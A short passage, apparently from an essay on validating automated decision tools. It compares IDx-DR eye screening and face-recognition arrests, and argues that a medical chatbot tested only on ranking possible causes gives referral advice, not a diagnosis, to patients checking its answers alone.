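A second test justifies a looser rule only if it is independent of the first and people use it. Many false positives are acceptable from IDx-DR because they lead to an eye examination. A photo lineup after a face search isn't independent of the search, and several of the wrongful arrests happened despite printed disclaimers.

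Patients at home often have only their own judgement to check a chatbot's answer. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of 1,298 people in which participants using language models identified the relevant medical conditions less accurately than those using their usual resources, even though the models did well when tested alone. A chatbot tested only on ranking possible causes shouldn't tell such a patient "this mole is a melanoma". It could tell them to have a doctor look at the mole this week, once its developer has shown that this advice catches enough melanomas to justify the extra visits.
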